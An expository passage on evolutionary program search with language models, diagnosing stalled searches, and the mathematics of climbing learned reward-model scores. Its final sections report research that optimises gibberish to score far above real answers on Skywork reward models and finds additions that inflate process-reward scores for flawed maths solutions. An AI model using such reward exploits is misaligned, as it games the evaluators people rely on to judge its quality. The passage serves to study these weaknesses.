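Researchers in genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, knew early that random character edits are impractical. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that such edits allow too many possible actions, so most systems work with larger pieces, such as whole if/else blocks or branches of a program's tree structure.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used a language model as the mutation operator instead. The model had learned from real code changes and programmers' descriptions of them, so its proposals resembled edits a person might make. The team combined it with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds. The search produced hundreds of thousands of Python programs that build working robots in a simulated world called Sodarace, a task the model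 had not seen in its original training. The researchers then used these programs to train a second model, which designs a robot for a given terrain.

### Several changes in one move

Protein experiments also provide evidence that language models help on rugged landscapes. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with a simple evolutionary algorithm on five protein landscapes. Each search kept 200 sequences and added 100 new ones in each of eight rounds. The simple algorithm joined parts of two parent sequences and, 30% of the time, changed one randomly chosen amino acid. The language models received two parent sequences and proposed a new one.

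The language models' advantage over the simple algorithm was largest on a synthetic landscape with strong interactions between sites, where their best sequences scored 59.5% to 103.8% higher. The gains were small or mixed on GB1, the protein with four varied sites from an earlier section, where the simple algorithm already did well, and on a fluorescent protein, where several methods came close to the maximum.

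We would expect this pattern if language models can make several coordinated changes at once. But the simple algorithm was a weak comparison, because its mutations never changed two sites together. A random operator that sometimes changed two or three would help separate the benefit of making several changes from the benefit of knowing which ones to make. The percentages also depend on the zero point, which Song and colleagues set by rescaling the synthetic scores so that −3 became 0 and 3 became 1.

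#### When good edits hide behind a bad one

Making several changes at once also has a drawback, because the search scores only their combined effect. Suppose a language model proposes five edits to a program that would individually change its score by +2, +1, +1, +0.5 and −6. If these effects add, the five edits together lower the score by 1.5, so the search rejects them all, including the four that would have raised it by 4.5. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the weakest-link effect in *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination*.

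If the bad edit lowered the score by 3 points instead of 6, the search would accept the bundle and keep the bad edit along with the good ones, like the hitchhiking bits in the first section.

Fu and colleagues built a system called HERO to separate good edits from bad ones. HERO prompts the model for several edits that don't overlap in the text, without showing it any scores. It discards every edit that crashes the program on its own, then scores combinations of the remaining edits and keeps the best one. Five edits have 31 possible combinations. When there are too many to test, HERO tests a sample.

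Fu and colleagues tested HERO on programs that play the board game Othello. Against a hard opponent, its program won 85% of games, compared with 15% and 10% for programs from two other language-model systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. When they made HERO apply each bundle of edits whole, the win rate fell to 44%. The same change lowered the share of shots that hit a ship from 28% to 16% in a hard version of Battleship, but left it at 34% in an easier version. Bundling seems to hide many useful edits on hard tasks. Some of the difference may come from extra testing, because each method got the same number of steps and a single HERO step can use dozens of evaluations.

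This explanation assumes that edits to separate parts of a program have additive effects. If the effects were exactly additive, HERO could score the five edits one at a time and keep those that help, which would take 5 evaluations instead of 31. Testing combinations is worth the extra evaluations when edits interact, as they often do. For example, one edit may add a required argument to a function, while another passes that argument where the program calls the function. Each edit crashes the program without the other, which is reciprocal sign epistasis. HERO's first filter would discard both, so the model has to propose such a pair as a single edit.

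### Programs that the model keeps returning to

A language model may also leave large parts of the landscape unvisited. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied this separately from selection by letting models edit programs without scoring them. Each chain of edits began with a short program that steers an agent around a grid. The model edited it, then edited the result, and so on for 300 steps, and the researchers accepted every valid program. They counted the different programs and the different structures in each chain. A structure is what remains of a program when blanks replace its specific actions, directions and tests.

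Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 chains with the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the prompt and three starting programs. The median chain visited about 10 structures, and 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20. They also ran 150 chains with a classical operator, which replaces a random branch of the program with a new random one. These chains visited about 143 structures on average.

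The wording of the prompt made a large difference that was hard to predict. The researchers picked four prompts from across the range and ran 30 more chains with each:

| Operator | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random branch replacement | About 270 | About 143 |
| Prompt asking for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Prompt asking for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
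| Prompt asking for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Prompt asking for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

A chain that visits 52 programs in 300 steps returns to a program it has already visited in about five steps out of six. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. The size of the starting program made only a modest difference, so a restart (see the next section) may not be enough to reach new structures.

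Other models varied just as widely. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as 6 programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 301 programs and 225 structures, so at least one of its chains never repeated a program. Reasoning made chains more varied for both models the researchers tested with and without it. But they ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt, so these comparisons are rough. They also used a tiny programming language unlike the code most models learn from, so chains in Python might look different.

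A real search differs from these chains because selection keeps bringing it back to good programs. If each proposal starts from the best program so far, it doesn't matter much where 300 unselected edits would lead. It matters more on a plateau, because an operator that keeps alternating between two programs won't cross the plateau even if the search accepts every tie.

The chains also don't show whether any programs with the missing structures are better, and reaching more structures helps only if some are. Gurkan and colleagues never ran the programs to see what they did, and most of the classical operator's 143 structures may be useless.

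### Frequent small gains or a wider reach

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* that variety was a poor guide to success. They ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks. Depending on the task, the candidates were short programs for packing items into bins, equations, prompts or routes through a set of cities. All the models began each task with the same population. Each run produced 300 proposals, in 30 generations of ten, and two runs for each model and task gave 72,000 proposals in total.

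Zhang and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the runs with high final scores. They compared the model's ability without search, measured as its best score in 12 direct attempts, with the breakthrough rate, which is how often a generation produced a new best score. The breakthrough rate explained about twice as much of the variance in final scores as direct ability did. The average novelty of a model's proposals explained almost none.

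Part of this relationship is automatic, because a run can't rise far above its starting population without setting new best scores. The breakthrough rate comes from the same runs as the final scores, so it describes how good runs proceed but can't guide the choice of model before the search. One option would be to measure it in a short pilot run with each model.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a valid proposal scored higher than its own parents. This estimates the improvement probability p, averaged over the parents that the search used. Adding it to a statistical model with direct ability and the average distance between parents and offspring raised the share of variance explained from 20% to 37%. Models that made larger changes tended to finish lower, but this pattern disappeared once the analysis accounted for how often improvements occurred, so large changes were apparently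 a disadvantage only because they improved on the parents less often.

To test whether improvement rates cause success, Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of a good refiner's proposals with those of a model that had similar direct ability but improved on parents less often. Final scores fell sharply on a 60-city route and on bin packing, and less consistently on prompts. They acknowledge that the two models may have differed in other ways, but the experiment still shows that adding a second operator can lower final scores. A second operator is worth adding only if it finds improvements that the first hardly ever proposes, as the prompt for a new algorithm did in the made-up case.

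New best scores were more likely in generations with more novel proposals, but only if the population stayed close together in one region. When the population was spread out, novel proposals rarely led to improvement.

These results favour operators that refine programs that are already good, but the budget was small. With 300 proposals, a search has only a 10% chance of finding an improvement that the model proposes once in about 2,850 attempts, so rare improvements could hardly affect the results. New best scores came mostly in the early generations. A much longer run might use up the likely improvements, and the range of programs the model can propose would then matter more. The models in the study are also from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and stronger models probably find improvements more often.

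Some of Song and colleagues' other experiments suggest what can happen with a larger budget. They searched for molecules with high predicted activity against a protein called JNK3, with up to 10,000 evaluations per run, and compared language models with a classical genetic algorithm called Graph GA:

| Operator | Ten best molecules, average over the run | Ten best molecules, at the end |
|---|---|---|
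| Graph GA | 0.548 | 0.890 |
| GPT-5 | 0.695 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.865 | 0.935 |

GPT-5 did better than the classical algorithm over the run as a whole but finished well behind it. Song and colleagues observed that GPT-5 proposed more duplicate molecules, which is consistent with a search that improves quickly and then keeps revisiting the same region. They caution that GPT-5 also ran at a different sampling temperature from most of the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the classical algorithm both over the whole run and at the end, so a fast start doesn't have to lead to a poor final result.

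Whether the benefit of coordinated edits outweighs the drawback of a model proposing the same few structures depends on the search budget. With a small budget, an operator whose edits often improve on the parent program is probably the better choice, even if it reaches few structures. With a large budget, it makes sense to check how many proposals are duplicates, and to give part of the budget to another prompt or model once most of them are. The section on program evaluators discusses whether such a search beats sampling many programs from the same model.

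### Reading a landscape from a recorded search

No one can list all the programs a language model might propose, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, studied the landscape through records of actual searches. They treated two programs as neighbours if the model had generated one from the other. The searches covered six tasks, including packing bins, planning delivery routes and fitting a formula to bacterial growth. They compared six models on one task, the travelling salesman problem. Each run kept 20 programs and evaluated up to 2,000.

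The resulting graphs look rugged. Liu and colleagues report many local peaks with similar scores, especially in routing and packing tasks. They found no funnel, meaning the peaks don't get steadily higher towards one central region. Score distributions also differed between tasks. In most of the routing and packing tasks, about 80% of programs scored in the best fifth of the range. In the formula-fitting task, 98% scored far from the best, because a small change to a formula can greatly alter its output. In a task of driving a car up a hill, most programs did badly, a few did very well, and almost none were in between, so partial progress did little to raise the score.

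Much of this depends on the search as well as the landscape. Selection draws most parents from the good programs, so good programs are more common in the record than they would be in a random sample. Liu and colleagues also found few connections between programs, averaging 2.2 to 4.8 per program depending on the model. But if the model had generated every program from exactly one parent, the average would be just under 2 on any landscape. The graph includes only the proposals the search happened to make, so most of the possible neighbours are missing.

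Missing neighbours produce false peaks, as in the incomplete genetic data earlier. Suppose each proposal has a 5% chance of improving the program it starts from, and the search draws three proposals from every program. About 86% of the programs will then look like peaks because they have no better offspring on record, even though finding an improvement to any of them would take only 20 more proposals on average.

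Population size changed the graphs too. Liu and colleagues varied the population from 2 to 50. Small populations concentrated on a few areas, while larger ones searched more widely and left more peaks unexplored. The model and task were the same throughout, so these differences came from how the search chose parents.

A fairer map needs starting programs chosen independently of the search. An analyst could take 30 programs with a wide range of scores, draw 100 proposals from each, and record how many score higher than their starting program. This takes 3,000 evaluations, more than Liu and colleagues used in a whole run, but it directly estimates p, the probability that a proposal improves on its starting program, and shows how p falls as scores rise.

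When a search stalls at a program, the failed proposals already provide an estimate of that program's improvement probability. If 100 independent proposals have all failed, the probability is very likely below 3%, and after 1,000 failures it is very likely below 0.3%. These limits apply only to the model, prompt and sampling settings that produced the failures. If any of these changes, the count has to start again, because the new operator has its own landscape.

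## What to do when a search has stalled

When the best score has not improved for a long time, the current candidate may be a peak, lie on a plateau, or have a better neighbour that the search rarely tries. The log of failed proposals helps tell these cases apart.

### Reading the log

After m independent failed proposals, the 95% upper bound on the improvement rate is about 3/m, because a higher rate would produce m failures in a row less than 5% of the time. The previous section's limits for 100 and 1,000 failures follow this rule, and the limit after 600 failures is 0.5%. The failures provide no matching lower bound, because the next improvement could take 200 more proposals or never come.

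On a string of 100 bits, a climber that flips one random bit at a time has a 1% chance of trying any given neighbour on each attempt. After 300 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the share of neighbours that are fitter is about 1%, or one neighbour, so the string is probably a peak. Scoring each of the 100 neighbours once would show whether it is, with a third as many evaluations.

When improvements are becoming rare, the log usually shows longer and longer waits between them before the search appears to stall. On a 100-bit OneMax problem, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs an average of 135 evaluations to find an improvement when two bits are wrong and 270 when one is. With one wrong bit, it fails 300 times in a row about a third of the time, so a run of that length is no reason to change the search.

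A plateau produces many ties between different candidates. More than a third of the copies the (1+1) algorithm makes are identical to their parent, so a log that counts them as ties suggests a plateau where there is none. If the ties are real, accepting them does not lower fitness and lets the search drift.

A fourth possibility, when scores are noisy, is that the best candidate got one lucky score that nothing else can beat. Scoring it again a few times is an easy way to check.

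### Larger changes

If the candidate is a peak, the search can try changing more at once. Take the Jump example with 100 bits, where the last five zeros have to flip in the same copy. Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, worked out how the wait depends on the mutation rate. If each bit flips with probability p, the average wait to cross a gap of k bits is

1/(p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)).

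The standard rate of 1/n takes 2.6 × 10^10 evaluations, while a rate of 5/n takes about 4 × 10^8, or 62 times fewer. The best rate is always k/n.

But k is rarely known in advance. At 2/n or 10/n, crossing the five-bit gap takes about five times as long as at 5/n, and the slowdown from a wrong guess grows exponentially with the width of the gap. A high rate also makes easy improvements harder to find, because most copies change several bits that were already right.

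Doerr and colleagues (2017) draw a new mutation rate for every copy. The rate is α/n, where n is the number of bits and α is a whole number between 1 and n/2, chosen with probability proportional to α^(−β). This distribution has a heavy tail, so large values are uncommon but not negligible. With 100 bits and β = 1.5, 43% of copies use the standard rate of 1/n and 4% use 5/n. They proved that, for a gap of any width k, the wait is longer than with the ideal rate by a factor of at most order k^(β−0.5). In their tests with a gap of eight bits, the heavy-tailed version was at least 2,000 times faster than the standard one.

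### Waiting for evidence before changing more

Rajabi and Witt (2020), in *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms for Multimodal Optimization*, proposed raising the rate only after a stall. Their method, stagnation detection, starts at 1/n and goes from r/n to (r + 1)/n after

2(en/r)^r ln(nR)

failures in a row, where R is ideally the number of different scores. Any improvement resets the rate to 1/n. With n and R both 100, the search allows about 5,000 failures at 1/n, 340,000 at 2/n and 14 million at 3/n.

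These thresholds are much stricter than the 3/m rule. If there is an improvement r flips away, the chance of missing it during the stage meant for it is at most 1/(nR)², or one in 100 million here. A long search applies the test many times, so a 5% chance of error each time would soon add up.

The table gives the average number of evaluations for 100 bits, calculated from these formulas:

| Mutation | Crossing a gap of five | Fixing one last wrong bit |
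|---|---|---|
| Rate 1/n | 2.6 × 10^10 | 270 |
| Rate 5/n | 4.2 × 10^8 | 3,200 |
| Heavy-tailed, β = 1.5 | 1.8 × 10^9 | 460 |
| Stagnation detection | 4.5 × 10^8 | 270 |
| Exactly five flips every time | 7.5 × 10^7 | Impossible |

*Stagnation Detection with Randomized Local Search* (2021) combines the last two rows by flipping exactly r bits at each stage.

Doerr and Rajabi (2022) point out in *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* that stagnation detection can waste time when many better candidates lie a few flips away. Suppose 25 of 100 bits are wrong and fixing any three at once crosses the gap. Then 2,300 different three-bit flips work, and the ordinary (1+1) algorithm finds one in about 1,200 evaluations. The exact-flip version of stagnation detection first has to go through all 5,050 one-bit and two-bit changes several times. Doerr and Rajabi propose following the stages most of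 the time but occasionally flipping more or fewer bits, with the difference drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution.

Stagnation detection also does nothing until the search stalls, which can be too late. Rajabi and Witt built a function on which small steps lead steadily into a trap, while a higher mutation rate from the start leads to the optimum. With 1,000 bits, a fixed rate of 8/n found the optimum in 98% of runs, while stagnation detection found it in fewer than one in 1,000.

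### Combining different candidates

A search that keeps several candidates can cross the same gap in far fewer evaluations. Suppose two strings each have five zeros, all in different places. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent at random, so it gets all ten positions where the parents differ right once in 1,024 attempts. Allowing for the mutation that follows, crossing the gap takes about 2,800 evaluations instead of 26 billion. If the parents share one zero, crossover can't fix that position, and the number rises to about 69,000.

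Such different parents are hard to get because copies of one string tend to take over a population. Dang, Friedrich and colleagues (2016) showed in *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* that crossover followed by mutation creates some variety without any special rule. The resulting bound is of order n^(k−1) log n, only a factor of n/log n better than mutation alone. Removing duplicates improves this only to order n^(k−1) for gaps of three or more, because two different strings can still be close together.

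Rules that favour distance between strings do much better. Breaking ties in favour of the strings that differ most lowers the bound to order n log n + nk log k + 4^k. For 100 bits and a gap of five, no term is much above 1,000, although the bound omits constant factors. Evolving strings on separate "islands" before crossing them works about as well.

In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, Opris and Antipov (2026) got most of this benefit by changing only how the algorithm chooses parents for crossover. If it often picks the two most distant strings, the time to solve Jump is of order k4^k n log n. Mutation occasionally produces a pair further apart than any before, and crossover then makes more pairs at that distance, so the population doesn't lose the added diversity. Researchers had mostly assumed in earlier proofs that crossover reduces diversity.

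Crossover can also repair a single large mutation. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (Eremeev and Topchii, 2026) analyses an algorithm that makes many heavily mutated copies, picks the best, and crosses it with the original to undo the harmful flips. In a simplified version with 100 bits and a gap of five, each round could make 25,000 copies with 15 flips each, then 14,000 crosses that take a third of their bits from the best copy. A round succeeds about 40% of the time, so crossing the gap takes about 98,000 evaluations. HERO, the system described in the previous section, separates good program edits from bad ones in a similar way.

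These figures depend on how Jump is built. Its local peaks all surround the global one, so the correct parts of two local peaks are compatible. Where good combinations are incompatible, crossover mostly breaks them up, as Srivastava and colleagues report for recombination.

### Accepting worse candidates

The Metropolis algorithm flips one bit at a time and accepts a fitness loss of δ with probability e^(−δ/T), where T is the temperature. Simulated annealing is the same algorithm with a temperature that falls over time. It seems well suited to a narrow valley, since it only has to step down once and can then climb.

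*How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea on cliff functions, where the score drops once and then rises all the way to the optimum. It proves that even at the best temperature, Metropolis is slower on most of these functions than the (1+1) algorithm, which never accepts a loss.

It is easier for a stalled search to step down from a peak than to avoid climbing back up. Suppose the score drops when a string of 100 bits goes from 95 ones to 96. From there, flipping any of the four zeros moves the search forward, while flipping any of the 96 ones returns it to the old peak, so a random flip takes it back 96% of the time.

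Raising the temperature makes the Metropolis algorithm accept downward steps more often, but it also slows ordinary climbing. By one formula, reaching the top of OneMax with 100 bits takes about 730 evaluations if the algorithm accepts 1% of one-point losses, and about 3,400 if it accepts 5%. On Jump, where the score inside the gap falls towards the optimum, Metropolis needs exponential time.

Metropolis, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, is faster on some problems. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) studies an n-bit problem in which every local peak has a better candidate two bit flips away. A broad class of single-parent algorithms that never accept a loss needs at least order n³ evaluations, and Metropolis is faster by a factor of roughly n. Annealing can also beat any fixed temperature, as it does on Valley, an artificial problem that it solves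 in polynomial time (Doerr and colleagues, 2023).

Another option is non-elitist selection, which replaces the parent with the best of λ offspring even if that offspring is worse. This works only in a narrow range of λ, because the search loses its gains if λ is too small and almost never accepts a loss if λ is too large. Doerr and colleagues (2023) cite a cliff function that this method solves in polynomial time, but the time grows as about 6.2^λ, so two extra offspring make the search about 38 times slower.

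### Restarting or continuing

A restart gives up the current candidate for a new starting point. Let X be the number of proposals a fresh run needs to reach a target score. If the search restarts every L proposals, it reaches the target after an average of

E[min(X, L)]/P(X ≤ L)

proposals, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose a fifth of runs succeed, after 100 proposals on average, and the search stops the others at 250. An attempt then costs 220 proposals on average, and reaching the target takes 1,100. Restarting makes sense if the present run is likely to need more than that.

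Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, applied this calculation to a language-model search. In 52 runs of up to 30 iterations each, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and revised programs to control a simulated steel-rolling mill, usually producing one program per iteration. Half of the runs found their best program by iteration 4, though the mean was iteration 8.

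Early stalls are common, but enough runs recover to make it worthwhile to continue for a while past iteration 4. When Siboni and colleagues compared whole budgets, runs of 10 or 20 iterations did about as well as the best mix they could find in hindsight. With a budget of 40 iterations, the best mix reached an expected score of 45, compared with 36 for 40 separate one-iteration runs. Runs of 30 iterations also fell behind, by up to 2.4 points.

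The median is also early partly because 35 runs stopped before their planned length, and runs that were doing badly were more likely to stop early. The conclusions about run length held in the 17 runs that reached their planned length, but the study covers only one task and essentially one model.

The best cutoff depends on the target, which makes it hard to choose one for a new task. It was 12 iterations for a score of 30 and 24 for a score of 45. Luby's schedule avoids the choice by using runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, multiplied by some unit. In theory, it takes longer than the best cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor. In simulations based on the 52 runs, it needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best cutoff with a unit of five, and up to 2.8 times as many with a unit of one.

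Restarts changed the starting point, but the model's tendencies stayed the same and most runs converged on the same conventional style of controller. Asking for something radically different was risky. In one run, three of four such attempts scored between −80 and −89, compared with 55.5 for the best program in the study. In another, a radical attempt at iteration 10 also scored worse, but the model reused ideas from it in a better program at iteration 14.

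### Perturbing and improving again

A middle course between restarting and continuing is to perturb the current candidate, improve the result by local search, and keep it if it is at least as good as before. Chemists call this basin-hopping. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) had a language model write the parts of such a search. Each program it evolves contains functions to create a starting candidate, improve a candidate, and perturb a candidate by a chosen amount. A fixed procedure improves several starting candidates, picks the best, and then alternates perturbation and improvement, going from very large perturbations to very small ones in each round.

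ImprovEvolve searched for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 equal smaller hexagons. Its best outer hexagon had a side length of 3.9245, compared with 3.9301 for Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Over three runs each, ImprovEvolve averaged 3.9261 and an otherwise identical system that evolved complete solvers averaged 3.9309.

Both halves of the procedure seem to matter:

| Procedure | Starting candidates | Rounds of perturbation | Best side length |
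|---|---|---|---|
| Many starts only | 1,000 | 0 | 3.9282 |
| Perturbation only | 1 | 100 | 3.9269 |
| Both | 100 | 5 | 3.9245 |

At around ten perturbations per round, the combined version made far fewer local improvements than either of the other versions, so extra effort doesn't explain its lead. But these are single best results, and the differences are small.

The size of the disturbance also matters. In a packing of 17 hexagons, a huge disturbance scattered them all, and local improvement returned the side length to its previous value of 4.619. A disturbance about a sixth as large led to a new arrangement with a side length of 4.6136.

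Kravatskiy and colleagues also considered accepting worse packings, as annealing does, but found little practical benefit. High temperatures prevented full refinement, and low ones hardly improved the chance of escape. Accepting losses can also mean abandoning an arrangement that would have led to the best one, and the search may take a long time to find it again.

### Keeping more than the best candidate

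Several of these remedies need candidates other than the current best. An archive such as the one MAP-Elites builds keeps many kinds of candidate, which provides different parents for recombination and other points from which to resume the search. It may also hold a candidate that scores lower now but has more room to improve, like the *E. coli* clones that overtook fitter rivals in Lenski's experiment.

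There is little direct evidence that archives end stalls in language-model searches. Kravatskiy and colleagues used MAP-Elites but sorted programs only by score. In preliminary tests, adding several islands and also sorting by code complexity brought no benefit. An archive also spreads the budget over more parents, many of which may never lead to improvements.

Keeping variety can also help by providing several solutions to choose from. Siboni and colleagues selected four complementary controllers from one run, simulated all four on each new job and used the best. On jobs not used to select the four, this scored 64.7 on average, compared with 60.6 for the best single controller.

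### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a language model is proposing programs in search of one that passes 500 tests. The best program so far passes 460, the last 600 proposals have not improved on it, and the budget allows 1,000 more. The scores have no noise, so a lucky score did not cause the stall. Only 18 proposals tied with the best program, and all of them fail the same 40 tests, so a plateau is unlikely to be the main problem.

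With no improvement in 600 proposals, the 3/m rule puts the improvement rate at 0.5% or less, but at 0.5% another 1,000 proposals would almost certainly succeed. Counting repeats can give a tighter bound. Suppose the 600 proposals contain only 150 different programs, of which 12 appeared just once. By a standard estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next proposal is new is about 12/600, or 2%. None of the 150 programs was an improvement, so if unseen programs are no better than those already seen, the 3/m rule implies that at most about 2% of them are improvements. The improvement rate per proposal is then at most about 0.04% (2% of 2%), and 1,000 more proposals have at most a 33% chance of success, which means the program is close to a peak for this model and prompt.

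Restarting looks better. If 4 of 20 earlier runs passed more than 460 tests within 250 proposals, four restarts have a 59% chance of at least one success, though the success rate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 runs.

Another option is to combine the current program with one from an earlier run. One of those runs ended at 455, but only 10 of the tests its program fails are among the 40 that the current program fails, so a program that combined the strengths of both could pass 490. The search could use 100 proposals on a prompt that contains both programs, which would give a 95% chance of success if 3% of such proposals work. If they all fail, the remaining 900 proposals are enough for three restarts, with a 49% chance of success instead of 59%. The trial is therefore worth making if it has more than a one in five chance of working, which it probably does because the two programs'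 failures overlap so little.

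## Climbing the score of a learned reward model

No simple test measures whether an essay is good or an answer is helpful, so developers of language models train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict human judgements, and use its output as the score. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the model's predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This chance is 88% when the first answer leads by 2 points and 99.3% when it leads by 5.

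A search can climb this score by changing one answer at a time, but developers more often use the score to train the language model itself by reinforcement learning. Each candidate is then a full set of the language model's weights, its score is the average reward of its answers, and each training update is a small step.

### Whether the score can rise forever

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and its output is linear within each one. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that, far enough from the data, the output along any straight line from the origin rises or falls at a constant rate or stays level. Each region is convex, so the line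 passes through it at most once. There are finitely many regions, so the endless last part of the line must lie in a single one.

For example, the network 2·max(0, x) − 1.5·max(0, x − 1) has a slope of 2 between 0 and 1 and 0.5 above 1, so stepwise selection that starts above 0 can keep raising the output by increasing x. The output is 3 at x = 3 and 51.5 at x = 100, even if no training example had an x above 3.

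Some ReLU networks do have a highest point, such as −max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which peaks at zero. The main theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns classifiers, which compare several outputs. As an input moves farther out in almost any direction, one output eventually outgrows the others, so the classifier's confidence in one class approaches 100% even if the input is meaningless. Networks built from bell-shaped bumps around the training examples instead give every class nearly the same confidence far from the data, so a climber would find a plateau there.

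*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports runaway scores in networks trained to estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring. On complex tasks, the estimates for unfamiliar actions grew without control because each round of training used the previous round's inflated estimates as targets. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size, stopped the growth.

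#### Why text is different

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Text can't, because a language model reads it as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token selects one vector from a fixed list. A search over text therefore can't keep moving along a straight line. With 32,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^9,200 texts of 2,048 tokens. One of them has the highest score, so a climb that accepts only improvements must end.

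So large a number is little comfort by itself, because some landscapes on just 96 bits allow climbs of tens of thousands of steps. But the last stages of a typical reward model also limit the score directly. Let d be the width of the network, meaning the number of values h₁, …, h_d that it computes for a token. The final normalisation divides each value by the root mean square of all d of them:

nᵢ = hᵢ/√(mean of h² + ε),

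where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The squares of the nᵢ add up to at most d, so the vector n has a length of at most √d. The network then multiplies each nᵢ by a learned scale gᵢ and by a weight wᵢ, and adds the results to get the score. If we write uᵢ = gᵢwᵢ, the score is the dot product of u and n. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

|score| ≤ √d × ‖u‖,

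where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the vector of scaled weights.

With a width of 4, the values (3, 1, 1, 1) and (300, 100, 100, 100) both become about (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). If every uᵢ is 0.5, both score 1.73, and no input can score above 2. Ball and colleagues make a similar argument for their networks, but their published formula omits the factor √d.

Public reward models have this form. The code in the model card from Skywork, which develops a leading series of reward models, loads its Llama-based model as a classifier with a single output. Among the versions of the Llama code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *modeling flash llama* contains the normalisation formula with its learned scales, and *modeling tcss* applies the normalisation as the final step before a linear layer. If that layer also adds a constant, both limits shift by that constant. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*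 gives a default width of 4,096 for Llama, so √d is 64.

This limit is very loose. If n pointed in a random direction, the score would typically be about ‖u‖ in size, and the limit is 64 times that.

Normalising an earlier layer also helps. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained small networks on points from a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the range of the data, ordinary networks continued the trend at its edge, while networks with one normalised layer soon levelled off. Ziomek et al. prove that the output stays bounded for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. They also show that normalisation alone doesn't keep the bound small, since some weights fit the training data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

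The number format further limits how many improvements a climb can have. Skywork's card loads the model in bfloat16, which has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. There are 163 distinct scores above +17.5 and up to +43.75, so a climb from the lower score to the higher can have at most 163 improvements.

### High scores for gibberish

An upper limit on the score does not determine which texts score close to it. For a search, the limit matters less than whether the uphill paths stay among texts whose scores still reflect their quality.

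Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for meaningless text with high scores on two Skywork reward models. The one based on Llama had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The table gives average scores on 100 prompts, using the more successful of two searches for each model:

| Text | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
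|---|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish | +43.8 | +16.9 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.5 | +8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |

On the Llama-based model, all 800 gibberish texts scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, by an average of 26 points. Taken literally, the preference formula implies a 1 in 260 billion chance that a person would prefer the GPT-5 answer.

Random tokens scored badly, so these reward models don't simply favour anything unfamiliar. The false peaks are so rare that independent sampling would probably never find one, but a search can follow the slopes that lead to them. The winning search on the Llama-based model started from text with an average score of −18.

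The score doesn't always rise smoothly as more of the text is included. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the gibberish from the less successful search on the Llama-based model, every version seven-eighths of the original length or shorter scored lower on average than GPT-5's answers. Including the last eighth raised the average from about +7 to above +30.

These results show that false peaks exist and that a search can climb them from a very low starting point. They don't show that a search that starts from sensible answers will reach one, because this search had no penalty for leaving ordinary language. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Most of its answers were still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting. Only 1% to 3% had above-average scores but quality in roughly the bottom 3% of the original model's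 answers.

#### Wide peaks and a model that resisted

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score the separate steps of a solution. They searched for additions that raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. On a small Skywork model with 1.5 billion weights, these additions raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same additions raised the average for flawed solutions to the next year's problems from 0.31 to 0.92.

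The peak was also wide. Tiwari and colleagues varied the additions and found that the volume under the resulting surface of scores was 2.2 times as large as around random additions. A search is more likely to find a wide peak, just as the high peaks in *folA* were easier to reach because they had large basins. Small changes to the text also don't remove the false score when the peak is wide.

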